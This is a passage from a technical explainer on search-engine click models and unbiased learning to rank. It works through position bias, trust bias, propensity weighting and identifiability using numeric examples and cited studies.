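Eₖ is 1 if the user examines position k, and Sₖ is 1 if the page there satisfies them. The model assumes that a user who doesn't examine a result examines none below it. If γ and every s(d) are 1, the model becomes the cascade model.

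Each document now has two scores, a(d) and s(d). Its relevance is their product, a(d) × s(d), which is the probability that someone who sees the caption ends up satisfied. Chapelle and Zhang tried different values of γ and got the best predictions at 0.9, which suggests that users are fairly persistent.

Setting γ to 1 worked almost as well, and it makes the arithmetic much easier. Users then keep going until something satisfies them, so the last click must have been the satisfying one and nobody looked below it. Apart from a small adjustment for documents with little data, the estimates are simple ratios:

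a(d) = clicks on d / sessions in which d was at or above the last click

s(d) = sessions in which d was the last click / clicks on d

Suppose two pages each appear at or above the last click in 200 sessions. The first has an enticing title and gets 120 clicks, but only 30 of them are the last of the session. Its attractiveness is 0.6 and its satisfaction is 0.25, so its relevance is 0.15. The second has a dull title and gets 60 clicks, of which 48 are the last. Its attractiveness is 0.3 and its satisfaction is 0.8, so its relevance is 0.24. This model therefore ranks the second page higher, even though the first gets more clicks.

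Of course, people also stop because they have given up, and the simplified version counts that as success.

### One session under each model

Suppose a page has five results and the user clicks 1 and 3. Joachims's 2002 rule gives one preference, 3 over 2, and leaves out 4 and 5, whereas a click model gives probabilities for all five results.

The following values are made up for illustration. Before the session, every result has an attractiveness of 0.5. In the position-based model, the examination probabilities are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. In the user browsing model, the probability is 0.9 for a result directly below the last click and 0.6 for one two places below. In the Bayesian network model, every page satisfies half of those who click it, and γ is 0.9.

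For the position-based and user browsing models, the lack of a click changes the probabilities as follows, where e is the examination probability that applies to the result and a is its attractiveness:

P(examined | no click) = e(1 − a) / (1 − e·a)

P(attractive | no click) = a(1 − e) / (1 − e·a)

For result 2 in the position-based model, the first gives 0.4/0.6 = 67% and the second gives 0.1/0.6 = 17%. In the Bayesian network model, the chance that a user saw one result depends on what happened at the others, so the calculation must cover every way the session could have gone.

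| Model | 2 seen | 4 seen | 5 seen | 2 attractive | 4 attractive | 5 attractive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position-based | 67% | 25% | 11% | 17% | 38% | 44% |
| User browsing | 82% | 82% | 43% | 9% | 9% | 29% |
| Bayesian network | 100% | 18% | 15% | 0% | 41% | 42% |

The cascade model is missing because it gives this session a probability of zero. Under the model, the user leaves after clicking result 1, so a later click on result 3 is impossible.

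Under the position-based model, there is a one in three chance that the user never saw result 2, even though they clicked the result below it. In the Bayesian network model, the click on result 3 means the user examined result 2 and rejected it. The 0% applies only to this session, and the document's overall score is an average over many sessions.

The user browsing and Bayesian network models differ most on result 4. It is directly below a click, so in the user browsing model the user almost certainly saw it and wasn't interested. In the Bayesian network model, the user had probably finished before reaching it, because the chance that result 3 satisfied them starts at 50% and rises to 74% when no further clicks follow. Result 1 attracted the user but can't have satisfied them, since they carried on. One session isn't enough to show which account of result 4 is right.

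### Estimating the hidden values

In practice, engineers have to estimate all of these values from the log. The difficulty is circular: they could easily calculate attractiveness if they knew who had looked, and they could estimate who had looked if they knew how attractive the results were. The usual solution is expectation-maximisation, or EM, which alternates between the two. For the position-based model it works like this:

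1. Start with rough guesses for every e(k) and a(d).
2. Go through every impression in the log and calculate the probability that the user examined the result and the probability that they found it attractive. If they clicked, both are 1. If they didn't, use the two formulas above.
3. Set each a(d) to the average of the attractiveness probabilities for that document and query, and each e(k) to the average of the examination probabilities at that position.
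4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing much.

For example, a document might get 30 clicks from 100 impressions in second place, with e(2) fixed at 0.8 for simplicity. If the first guess for its attractiveness is 0.5, each of the 70 impressions without a click counts as 0.167 of an attractive one. The new estimate is (30 + 70 × 0.167)/100 = 0.417. The next two rounds give 0.388 and 0.379, and the estimates settle at 0.375, which is the clickthrough rate of 0.3 divided by 0.8.

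In a real run, e(2) also changes, and its value depends partly on the other documents shown in second place. Some documents must have appeared at several positions. Otherwise, a bad position or a bad document could explain a low clickthrough rate equally well.

### Predicting clicks

Researchers usually judge a click model by how well it predicts clicks in sessions not used to fit it. One measure is log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what users did. It is 0 for perfect prediction and negative otherwise. With the made-up values above, the position-based model gives the example session a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.065, whose natural logarithm is −2.7.

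The other common measure is perplexity. For position k, it is

2^(−(1/N) Σ [c log₂ q + (1 − c) log₂(1 − q)])

where N is the number of test sessions, c is 1 if the user in a session clicked position k and 0 if not, and q is the predicted probability of that click. The sum runs over all the sessions. A perfect model scores 1 and a coin toss scores 2. A model that always gave 80% to what actually happened would score 1/0.8 = 1.25. Researchers then average the scores over all positions.

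Chuklin (2017), in *Understanding and Modeling Users of Modern Search Engines*, compared ten click models on public data from Yandex. Chuklin fitted them to the first 75% of a million sessions, tested them on the rest, and repeated the experiment on 15 different sets of a million sessions. These are the results for the first set, with log-likelihood averaged per result.

| Model | Log-likelihood (higher is better) | Perplexity (lower is better) | Fitting time |
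|---|---|---|---|
| One click probability for everything | −0.3727 | 1.5325 | 2 s |
| Average clickthrough rate at each position | −0.3017 | 1.3730 | 2 s |
| Cascade | −∞ | 1.3675 | 12 s |
| Position-based | −0.2757 | 1.3323 | 78 s |
| User browsing | −0.2568 | 1.3321 | 114 s |
| Bayesian network | −0.2680 | 1.3311 | 1,661 s |
| Bayesian network with γ = 1 | −0.2940 | 1.3270 | 17 s |

The cascade model has a log-likelihood of minus infinity because the test data included sessions with several clicks. The user browsing model has the best log-likelihood, a score that a model can improve by using a session's earlier clicks to predict later ones. Chuklin calculated perplexity without using the earlier clicks, and the simplified Bayesian network did best on that measure.

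The last four models have very similar perplexity. Replacing average clickthrough rates with the position-based model lowers it by 0.041, and the best of the more elaborate models lowers it by only another 0.005. The full Bayesian network took almost a hundred times as long to fit as its simplified version, even after Chuklin cut the time from 39 hours to 28 minutes by switching to a faster Python interpreter.

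### Recovering relevance

A model can predict clicks well without measuring relevance well. For instance, if a search engine rarely changes its rankings, the model can do well by learning which positions people click.

Chapelle and Zhang therefore tested attractiveness more directly. They took documents that had appeared both in first place and lower down, hid the sessions in which each document was first, and used the remaining sessions to predict its clickthrough rate in first place. The data came from 58 million sessions on the UK version of a commercial search engine. The Bayesian network model made the most accurate predictions. The position-based models did worse on documents with very large amounts of data, which is odd because more data should help.

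The query "myspace" shows why. British users normally saw uk.myspace.com first and www.myspace.com second. In second place, the American address had a clickthrough rate of 0.11. A result typically gets about twice as many clicks in first place as in second, so a logistic model that used only document and position predicted 0.21 there. When the engine put the American address first, its clickthrough rate was 0.97, close to the Bayesian network model's prediction of 0.95. Hardly anyone had been looking at second place, because the first result was what they wanted. Popular queries for particular sites have excellent first results and a lot of data, so these errors were concentrated where the position-based models should have been most reliable.

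The same weakness affects later work on training rankers. Many training methods weight clicks by propensity, the probability that a user examines a given position. Vardasbi, de Rijke and Markov (2020) point out in *Cascade Model-based Propensity Estimation for Counterfactual Learning to Rank* that researchers had estimated propensities assuming users follow the position-based model, although clicks often follow the cascade model.

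Chapelle and Zhang also ranked documents by their estimated relevance alone and compared the order with editors' grades. On 392 queries, the Bayesian network model scored an NDCG of 0.748 for the top five results, against 0.730 for the cascade model and 0.705 for the logistic model. These click estimates came fairly close to a conventional ranking function with hundreds of signals, which scored 0.795.

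But the satisfaction score, the model's main novelty, contributed very little. Ranking by attractiveness alone scored 0.744, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. One reason was that the model left out the rest of the page. If someone clicked result 8 and then the link to the next page, the model counted result 8 as a success. Chapelle and Zhang added two imaginary results, one for the advertisements and spelling suggestions at the top and one for the page links at the bottom. This raised NDCG to 0.765, and leaving out satisfaction now lowered it significantly, to 0.756. The model's estimates of satisfaction therefore depend heavily on recording what people do after their last click on a result.

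Some disagreements with editors would remain even if the estimates were perfect. The estimates and the editors' grades put 20% of document pairs in opposite orders. For "bank of america", editors preferred the home page, but most users went to the online banking page, and they probably knew better than the editors what they needed. For "travel insurance", users favoured well-known insurers over small specialists whose pages were more relevant, and they may just have trusted a familiar name. A click model can't distinguish between these two cases.

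### Users who break the rules

The cascade and Bayesian network models require clicks to go in order down the page, so Chapelle and Zhang discarded the roughly 3% of sessions with clicks out of order. Such sessions were more common in the Yandex data that Borisov and colleagues used. They made up about 7,400 of 100,000 test sessions, nearly a third of those with more than one click, and most of those with five or more. Discarding them removes many of the searches in which people struggled, which may be the most important ones to learn from.

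Browser tabs cause a different problem. A reader who commented on Linden's post in 2008 described opening several promising results in tabs before reading any of them. Someone who does this clicks the second result without knowing whether the first was any good, so a later click doesn't mean that an earlier page disappointed them.

Page design also affects which results users examine. Chuklin extended the user browsing model to pages that mix ordinary links with other kinds of result. The extended model gives each kind its own examination probabilities and gives each document a separate attractiveness for each likely intent. In a preliminary test on nearly 35,000 sessions with mobile app listings, it improved perplexity by about 9% over the original model.

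### Neural click models

Researchers can train a neural network to find the patterns instead of working out rules for each kind of page and user. Some networks keep the older structure. Hager and colleagues (2022), for example, describe a neural version of the position-based model that learns one number for each position and uses a network to predict relevance from a document's features. Multiplying the two gives the click probability, so it is still clear which part is attention and which is relevance. The network can also score a document that nobody has clicked yet, which a table of separate a(d) values can't do.

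Other networks drop the examination hypothesis. The click sequence model by Borisov and colleagues processes the list of results in both directions and predicts which positions the user will click and in what order. It can handle clicks that don't run from top to bottom, and it matched or beat earlier models on the standard task of predicting which results get clicked. But its internal values don't correspond to examination or attractiveness, so an engineer can't use them directly to correct for position bias.

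The improvement in prediction is also uneven. *De-Biased Modelling of Search Click Behavior with Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zahiri and colleagues, 2021) compared several models on three datasets. On the Yandex data, an earlier neural click model had a perplexity of 1.3406, barely better than the user browsing model's 1.3422. On logs from the website of the American hardware chain Home Depot, it scored 1.3937, worse than the Bayesian network's 1.3777. The paper's own model had the lowest perplexity on all three datasets. It uses two neural networks, one that takes account of whether the user saw a result and one that doesn't, so it again models examination explicitly.

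### How certain the estimates are

Chapelle and Zhang calculated the uncertainty of their estimates and left out the least certain ones when training a ranker. Most click models give only a single number for each value, without indicating how reliable it is. Suppose one document gets 3 clicks from 10 impressions in first place and another gets 300 from 1,000. Both have a clickthrough rate of 30%, so an engine that uses only these scores would treat them as equals. But if every rate was equally plausible beforehand, the first document's true rate could easily be anywhere from 11% to 61%, while the second's is probably between 27% and 33%.

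Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, replace the single number for each examination probability and each relevance score with a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers. The narrower the curve, the more certain the estimate. "Epistemic" uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge rather than from randomness in what an individual user does. The model stores the two numbers for each position directly, and a neural network predicts them for each document from its features, so documents with no click history get an estimate too. They report that their method captured uncertainty on data the model hadn't seen, while a standard training method failed to learn meaningful distributions.

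The widths of these curves are only approximate. Training searches for the distributions that make the logged clicks most probable on average, and the paper shows that this average is highest when every curve shrinks to a single point at the best-fitting value. In theory, then, training would remove the uncertainty the curves are meant to represent. A common remedy is to reward wider curves during training, but researchers choose the strength of that reward rather than estimating it from the data. The paper presents the approach as a useful heuristic, not an exact measurement.

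The model also treats the uncertainty in each parameter as independent of the rest. In the position-based model, the same clicks can come from high examination and low relevance or from the reverse, so overestimating one usually means underestimating the other. Separate curves can show that both values are uncertain, but not that their errors are linked.

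## Training a ranker on clicks with inverse propensity weights

A click model needs many clicks on the same result for the same query to estimate relevance reliably. Popular web queries provide enough clicks, but rare ones don't, and email search hardly ever does because each person searches a private mailbox. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2017) proposed taking only the examination probabilities from the click model. The ranker then learns relevance from individual clicks, each weighted to correct for the result's position.

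Researchers call this inverse propensity weighting. According to *A General Framework for Counterfactual Learning-to-Rank* (2018), it comes from survey sampling, where Horvitz and Thompson described it in 1952. If a survey reaches young people half as often as everyone else, the statistician counts each young respondent twice.

### Dividing each click by its propensity

In the position-based model, the probability of a click is p × r, where p is the propensity of the position and r is the relevance of the result. Now count each click as 1/p and each missing click as 0. The average count is

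(p × r) × (1/p) + (1 − p × r) × 0 = r

so the position has dropped out. Statisticians call an estimate unbiased if its average equals the true value, and researchers call this field unbiased learning to rank.

Suppose page A is in first place, which every user examines, and gets 30 clicks from 100 impressions. Page B is in fourth place, which 40% of users examine, and gets 16 clicks from 100 impressions. The raw clickthrough rate is higher for A, at 0.30 against 0.16. But only about 40 people looked at B, so its corrected rate is 0.16/0.4 = 0.40. A's rate stays at 0.30, so B should move above A.

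To train a ranker, Joachims and colleagues score a ranking by adding up the positions of its relevant results, so a lower total is better. They estimate this total for any new ranking S from old clicks:

loss(S) = Σ (position of the result in S) / (propensity of the position where the user clicked it)

The sum over all clicks is 30 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 110 with A first and 40 × 1 + 30 × 2 = 100 with B first. Training minimises this sum, so it favours B. Without the weights, the sums would be 62 and 76, and training would keep A first.

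Unclicked results don't appear in the sum, so it doesn't matter whether the user rejected them or never saw them. The learning method is the ranking support vector machine from 2002 with two changes. First, each click counts as a preference for that result over every other candidate for the query, not just the ones the user skipped. This avoids the main defect of Click > Skip Above, whose preferences all contradict the displayed order. Second, the method multiplies the penalty for violating a preference by 1/p.

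The estimate is unbiased only if every relevant result had some chance of being seen, and if propensity depends only on things the engine records. Users can make mistakes, as long as they do so equally often at every position. If users click 90% of the relevant results they examine and 10% of the irrelevant ones, the corrected click rates range from 0.1 to 0.9 instead of from 0 to 1, but the best ranking is the same.

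### Large weights and unstable estimates

A click counts as twenty at a position that only 5% of users examine. Suppose a page there has a true relevance of 0.4. Out of 100 impressions, it should get two clicks on average, which gives the correct estimate of 0.4. But there is a 13% chance that it gets none, for an estimate of 0, and a 14% chance that it gets four or more, for an estimate of at least 0.8. The standard deviation of the estimate is 0.28, compared with 0.05 for the same page in first place. The engine would need about 33 times as many impressions at the lower position to get an equally precise estimate.

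The simplest remedy is clipping, which replaces any propensity below a threshold τ with τ. With τ = 0.2, a click at the 5% position counts as five instead of twenty, and the standard deviation falls to 0.07. But the average estimate also falls, from 0.4 to 0.1, so the page now looks worse than page A, although it is better. Clipping brings back position bias for exactly the results that the weights were supposed to help, and at τ = 1 it removes the correction. Engineers usually choose τ by testing several values on clicks they have set aside.

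Doubly robust estimation starts from a model's prediction of the page's relevance, m, and uses clicks only to correct it. If the engine knew who had looked, the estimate from one impression would be

m + (o / p) × (c − m)

where o is 1 if the user examined the result and c is 1 if they clicked it. When the prediction is right, the correction averages zero even if p is wrong. When p is right, the correction removes the prediction's error on average. Hence the name: as Islam, Vasilaky and Zheleva (2026) explain in *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank Systems*, the estimate is unbiased if either part is accurate.

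A click log doesn't record o, so a version for search has to compare the clicks with p × m, the number the model expects. This makes it depend on p again, but it still repairs much of the damage from clipping:

m + (c − p × m) / max(p, τ)

If the model predicts 0.35 for the page above, the average estimate is 0.36, against 0.10 with clipping alone. A poor prediction of 0.1 gives an average estimate of only 0.18. The method therefore helps most when the engine can already predict relevance fairly well from the page's features.

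### Measuring how often people look

Computing the weights requires a propensity for each position, but only the ratios between these propensities matter. Multiplying every propensity by the same number scales all the weights by the same factor and does not change which ranking is best.

Engineers can measure the ratios between positions' propensities by showing some users the top few results in random order. Each position then gets results of the same average quality, so any difference in clicks comes from attention. A less disruptive experiment swaps the first result with the one at position k in some searches. If users click the original first result 30% of the time when it is shown first and 12% when it is shown fourth, the fourth position has 0.4 times the propensity of the first. Engineers can also swap neighbouring results, as FairPairs does, and multiply the ratios for positions 1–2,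 2–3 and 3–4 to get the ratio between the first and fourth.

Wang, Golbandi and colleagues (2018), in *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning to Rank in Personal Search*, measured how much such experiments worsened search results for users of two Google services, one for searching email and the other for stored files. They used mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the clicked result. It is 1 if people always click the first result and 0.5 if they always click the second.

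| Experiment | Email search | File search |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the top 3 (email) or top 5 (files) | −13.94% | −31.04% |
| Swap results 1 and 2 | −6.80% | −12.44% |
| Swap results 2 and 3 | −0.56% | +3.75% |
| Swap results 3 and 4 | +0.20% | +1.09% |
| Swap results 4 and 5 | +0.38% | +0.36% |

Only the changes in the first two rows are statistically significant. Shuffling and swapping gave very similar propensities, so there is little reason to shuffle. Swaps further down the page do users almost no harm, but people click there less often, so the experiment may need to run longer. Each of these experiments needs only a small share of traffic.

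Large search services can avoid even this drawback, because they constantly compare rankers by assigning users to them at random. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2019) describes how to reuse the logs of these tests, a method known as intervention harvesting. If one ranker put a page second for a query and another put it fifth, users saw it in one position or the other at random. The page's relevance was the same for both groups, so the ratio of its clickthrough rates in the two positions estimates the ratio of their propensities. Pooling many such pages makes the estimate more precise. The method doesn't change what users see, but the rankers have to put the same page in different positions often enough. If they always put the same page first, their logs provide no direct comparison between first place and any other position.

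Wang and his co-authors estimated propensities from ordinary clicks. Their version of expectation-maximisation predicts relevance from features of the query and document, so it can compare similar emails at different positions instead of needing the same email to appear at several. The estimates were fairly close to those from random swaps.

A seemingly easier approach, giving the ranker position as an extra input and ignoring it when ranking new results, did worse than making no correction. It lowered mean reciprocal rank by 4.44% in email search and 3.10% in file search. Position and quality are correlated in the log, so the model can attribute some of relevance's effect on clicks to position, and that part is lost when position is ignored.

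Other methods learn the propensities and the ranker together. *Unbiased LambdaMART* (2018), for example, fits both by minimising one objective. Joint learning also avoids showing users randomised results, but an error in either part can distort the other.

### Tests on simulated and real searches

Joachims and colleagues first tested their method on simulated clicks, where they knew the right answers. They trained a weak ranker on 1% of a public Yahoo collection of documents graded by raters, to stand in for the working search engine, and then generated clicks on its rankings. The chance that a simulated user examined a result was 1 divided by its position, so a result in tenth place had a 10% chance. About a third of the clicks went to irrelevant documents.

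As the number of clicks grew, the weighted ranker approached the quality of one trained on the raters' full set of grades. The unweighted ranker barely improved, because the extra clicks had the same bias. With little data, the unweighted ranker did better because large weights made the weighted one erratic, although clipping the weights reduced this problem.

The researchers also tested the method with deliberately wrong propensities. Overestimating the small ones did little harm and sometimes helped, because it reduced the largest weights, as clipping does. Underestimating them could be harmful, because it made the largest weights even larger. When the propensities are uncertain, it is therefore safer to correct too little than too much. These results are encouraging, but the simulated users all followed the position-based model, unlike real users.

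The live test took place on the search engine of arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers. Until then, the engine had used weights chosen by hand. The researchers measured propensities over seven days by swapping the top result with one at a random position among the first 21. They trained the rankers on about 7,200 ordinary clicks collected over 21 days and compared them by interleaving, which mixes results from two rankers in one list and counts the clicks on each ranker's results.

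The weighted ranker beat the hand-tuned one on 87 queries and lost on 48, with 83 ties. Against a ranker trained on the same clicks without weights, it won 95 and lost 60, with 102 ties. The second comparison is more informative because it separates the benefit of the weights from the benefit of learning from clicks at all. In that comparison, the weighted ranker won 61% of the queries that were not ties, and the probability of a result at least this strong by chance was 0.006.

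The weights in this test were fairly small. The smallest propensity was about 0.12, so no click had a weight much above eight. Joachims and colleagues smoothed their swap estimates by blending them with the ordinary clickthrough rate at each position. That rate exaggerates the effect of position, so some of the propensities may have been too low.

*Learning to Rank with Selection Bias in Personal Search* (Wang, Bendersky and colleagues at Google, 2016) had already used a similar correction for whole queries. Training usually leaves out searches without a click, which changes the mix of queries. *Learning with Sparse and Biased Feedback for Personal Search*, by Bendersky, Wang and colleagues, gives an example. Users click the relevant result every time for one query, where it is in first place, and half the time for another, where it is in second. If people type each query 100 times, the first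 supplies 100 training examples and the second only 50. Counting each of the 50 twice restores the balance. The 2016 paper reports significant improvements in live experiments on one of the world's largest personal search engines.

The 2018 paper gives figures for both services, based on about four million queries a week for two weeks. The results list disappeared as soon as the user clicked something, so no query had more than one click. This table shows the change in mean reciprocal rank compared with training on uncorrected clicks.

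| Source of the propensities | Email search | File search |
|---|---|---|
| Random swaps | +2.14% | +0.15% |
| Ordinary clicks | +1.95% | −0.07% |

In email search, estimating propensities from ordinary clicks gave most of the benefit without showing users random results, but in file search there was almost nothing to gain. Both findings come from replaying old clicks, weighted by the propensities from random swaps, rather than from live tests, so the figures are only as reliable as those propensities.

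The training method also mattered, because the weights suit methods that compare a clicked result with the others. Some rankers learn to predict a separate score for each result. They therefore learn from unclicked results too, and the engine has no record of which of those the user saw. Wang and his co-authors tried two ways of weighting this kind of training on the email data, and neither improved on the uncorrected version.

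### Clicks that come from trust

The correction tolerates mistaken clicks only if they are equally common at every position. Trust bias breaks this condition, because people are more likely to click a poor result when it is near the top. Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, added it to the position-based model:

P(click at position k) = p × [t × r + f × (1 − r)]

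Here t is the probability that someone who examines a relevant result clicks it, and f is the same probability for an irrelevant one. Both can vary with position. In logs from Gmail and Google Drive, most mistakes were clicks on irrelevant results near the top. People usually recognised relevant results even when they were lower down.

Suppose all users examine the result in first place, and 30% of them click it even if it is useless. 40% of users examine the result in fourth place, and 5% of those click it even if it is useless. Users who examine a relevant result always click it. Page C, in first place, is useless, and page D, in fourth place, has a relevance of 0.20.

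| | Page C, first place | Page D, fourth place |
|---|---|---|
| True relevance | 0 | 0.20 |
| Clickthrough rate | 0.30 | 0.096 |
| Divided by propensity | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| With the affine correction | 0 | 0.20 |

Dividing by propensity leaves page C on top even though it is useless, and changing the weights wouldn't fix this. Page C gets clicks, so its estimate stays above zero unless clicks in first place have a weight of zero, in which case a good page in first place would also get an estimate of zero. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2020) proves that no choice of propensity weights can remove trust bias.

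Their solution is to subtract before dividing. The formula for the click probability above has the form α × r + β, where β = p × f is the rate at which a useless page gets clicks at that position, and α = p × (t − f) is the difference that relevance makes. The corrected value of each impression is therefore

(click − β) / α

where click is 1 or 0. Its average is (α × r + β − β)/α = r. Mathematicians call a multiplication combined with a shift "affine", hence the name affine correction. In first place, β is 0.3 and α is 0.7, so a click counts as 1 and an impression without a click counts as −0.43. Page C's clicks and non-clicks cancel out. Unlike in simple weighting, a result can now lose credit when people see it in a prominent position and don't click.

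Agarwal, Wang and their co-authors used a different correction, which also reduced the weight of each click according to how likely it was to reflect real relevance. Their rankers did better in live experiments than rankers corrected only for examination. But this correction still only multiplies clicks, so it can't bring a useless page's estimate down to zero.

Both methods need more information than simple weighting. Shuffling results shows how often people click at each position on average, but the same average could come from many people looking carefully or from fewer people clicking because they trust the ranking. Agarwal, Wang and their co-authors therefore estimated the extra values with expectation-maximisation, which relies on the model being right. If β is too high, the affine correction will penalise good results for having been near the top.

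### Results that nobody saw

If an engine shows ten results, the eleventh has a propensity of zero and gets no clicks, so there is nothing to weight. This is a simple case of selection bias. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Unbiased Top-k Learning to Rank* that engines which show only the top k candidates usually have both selection bias and position bias. Correcting only for position makes the ranker fairer to the results shown, but excellent pages ranked below them may still get no credit.

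One solution is to vary which results the engine shows. Suppose an engine shows a page in fifth place in a random 10% of searches for a query and leaves it out of the rest. If 30% of users examine fifth place, the page's overall propensity is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, and each click on it counts as about 33 clicks. Researchers call this a policy-aware propensity because it accounts for the rankings the logging policy might have shown as well as the one it did show. The estimate is unbiased again, but some users see results that the engine rated worse, and the large weights make the estimate unstable.

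Ovaisi, Ahsan and colleagues (2020) instead borrowed a method that the economist James Heckman developed for samples that systematically leave some people out. One model estimates how likely the engine was to show each document. A second predicts clicks on the documents the engine showed, with an extra term that corrects for how they were selected. This method needs no random results, but Islam and colleagues object that it assumes a linear ranking model, which often can't capture how features work together. It also has to generalize from displayed documents to ones users were never shown.

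### Different users and different assumptions

The propensities so far describe an average user. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can produce wrong relevance estimates. In its example, the average user examines the second result 40% of the time, but the only person who types a certain query examines it 50% of the time. If the page in that position has a relevance of 0.4, that person clicks it in 20% of searches. Dividing 20% by the average propensity of 40% gives an estimated relevance of 0.5, which is too high. The error arises only when people differ both in how they read the page and in what they search for. If everyone typed the same mix of queries, the differences in reading would average out.

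Giving each user a separate propensity would remove the bias, but clicks by impatient users would get very large weights. Niu and colleagues instead average the propensities of the people who type each query. Suppose half of them examine a position 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Separate weights would be 1.1 and 10, while the average propensity of 0.5 gives every click at that position a weight of 2. The result is still unbiased if all users agree on which pages are relevant. That assumption is reasonable for a query like "bank of america" but weaker for "jaguar", where some people want the car and others the animal. Averaging outperformed separate weights in tests on two partly simulated datasets and one real one, especially when there was little data.

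Islam and colleagues avoid propensities by using control functions, a technique from econometrics. They first train a model to predict where the old engine ranked each result from the result's features. If the model predicts third place for a result the engine ranked seventh, the difference is four places. They then train the click model with extra inputs, the products of these differences and the result's features, which account for the effects of position. The method works with any ranking algorithm, and it did better than existing corrections on public benchmarks and industrial data.

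The method also assumes that the old engine's ranking errors vary more for some kinds of result, such as new items with few clicks, than for others. Without this, the leftover differences aren't enough to separate position from relevance. Islam and colleagues found this pattern in common benchmark datasets, but an engineer would have to check for it in each new log.

With every method here, engineers choose settings such as τ by checking which version does best on held-out data. If that data consists of raw clicks, they may choose the version that best reproduces the bias. Islam and colleagues therefore remove the estimated effects of position from the held-out clicks too. Joachims and colleagues had weighted their held-out clicks by propensity for the same reason.

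None of these corrections shows how much bias is left in the trained ranker. Gong, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, try to measure it as leakage, meaning the information about position, trust and other biases that gets into the ranker's relevance scores. Their method penalises leakage during training and includes a doubly robust estimate. They also prove a limit on how far the training loss can be from the loss under ideal conditions:

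gap ≤ 2L × √(D/2)

L is the largest possible loss on one example. D measures how much the examination and trust behind the logged clicks differ from an ideal case, such as one in which users see every result. The limit can be loose. If L is 1 and D is only 0.02, the limit still allows a gap of up to 0.2.

With position bias alone, their ranker scored an NDCG of 0.756 for the top ten results on the Yahoo collection, against 0.751 for the best alternative. With trust bias as well, it scored 0.740, against 0.715 for a method that learns propensities and relevance together. The gain was larger when the two biases interacted. But the examination probabilities it learned were off by 0.237 on average, only slightly better than the other method's 0.248. For a position with a true propensity of 0.4, an error of that size would give a click a weight of 1.6 or 6.1 instead of 2.5.

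## When position effects and relevance cannot be told apart

A ranker can learn badly wrong examination probabilities and still predict clicks perfectly. In the position-based model, the click rate is the examination probability multiplied by relevance, and many combinations of the two give the same click rate.

Suppose an engine always shows page A first and page B second, and users click A in 30% of searches and B in 10%. If everyone looks at the first result, A's relevance is 0.3. The estimate of B's relevance depends on how many people look at the second result, which the log doesn't record.

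| Share who look at second place | Relevance of A | Relevance of B | Clicks on A | Clicks on B | Better page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A |
| 20% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.10 | B |

Both rows match the log exactly, but they rank the pages in opposite orders. Even a billion more searches with the same ranking would only make the estimates of 0.30 and 0.10 more precise. The position-based model is therefore not identifiable from this log, meaning that more than one set of parameters fits the data. The engine could find out which row is right by sometimes showing B first. Users would click it there 20% of the time if half of them look at second place, and 50% of the time if only a fifth do. Without such evidence, as Gong and colleagues point out, a click model that fits the log may not predict how well a new ranking would work.

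### Linking the positions

In *Identifiability Matters*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) worked out when a click log determines the relevance of pages. In their graph, each position is a dot, and a line joins two dots if the same page appeared at both positions for the same query. The log determines relevance if and only if the lines connect all the dots into one network. Even then, it determines relevance only up to a common factor, which doesn't affect the order of the pages.

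Suppose page A appears in first and second place, with click rates of 0.40 and 0.20. Half as many people must look at second place as at first. Page B appears in third and fourth place, with click rates of 0.12 and 0.06, so fourth place gets half as many looks as third. But no page has appeared in both the top two positions and the bottom two. If everyone looks at first place, A has a relevance of 0.4, while B could have 0.3 (if 40% look at third place) or 0.6 (if 20% do). Now suppose page C appears in second and third place, with click rates of 0.25 and 0.20. Third place must get 80% as many looks as second, which is 40% of users, so B's relevance is 0.3 and A is more relevant.

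An engine therefore needs very few kinds of swap. If the positions fall into four unconnected groups, three well-chosen swaps will join them, although each needs enough impressions to measure a click rate. Chen and colleagues also calculate which swaps need the fewest impressions. To reach the same precision for a page with a relevance of 0.5, a swap between first place and a position that 10% of users examine needs five times as many impressions as a swap between first place and one that half of them examine.

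When swaps are impossible, an engineer can assume that two similar positions get equal attention, which joins the groups but introduces some error. Both remedies worked in a small simulation with two unconnected groups. Without them, three standard correction methods predicted clicks almost perfectly, but each produced a different wrong ranking, with an NDCG of only 0.857 to 0.925 for the top ten results. After either remedy, all three scored 0.997 or higher.

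Real search engines show the same page at different positions often enough to connect ten positions, but attention depends on more than position. Chen and colleagues examined TianGong-ST, a public log from the Chinese search engine Sogou, and treated each combination of position and result type as a separate condition. The 20,704 conditions fell into 2,900 unconnected groups. Adding detail to a model of attention can therefore make relevance harder to recover, because it divides the same clicks among more conditions.

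It is less clear how much this harms a ranker in practice. When Chen and colleagues added 5,000 artificial conditions to the Yahoo collection, joining the groups raised NDCG on new queries only from 0.741 to 0.745.

### Two-tower models

Most modern rankers predict relevance from features, so evidence about one page also applies to similar pages. A popular design is the two-tower model, which has one neural network for relevance and another for bias. The relevance tower takes features of the query and page, and the bias tower takes the position and sometimes the device or the result's height on the screen. Training adds their outputs to predict clicks:

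P(click) = σ(b(k) + r(x))

Here b(k) is the bias tower's output for position k, r(x) is the relevance tower's output for features x, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the sum into a probability. The engine uses only the relevance tower to rank new results. According to *Revisiting two tower models for unbiased learning to rank* (2022), the design assumes that position affects only whether users look at a result, so it doesn't account for trust bias.

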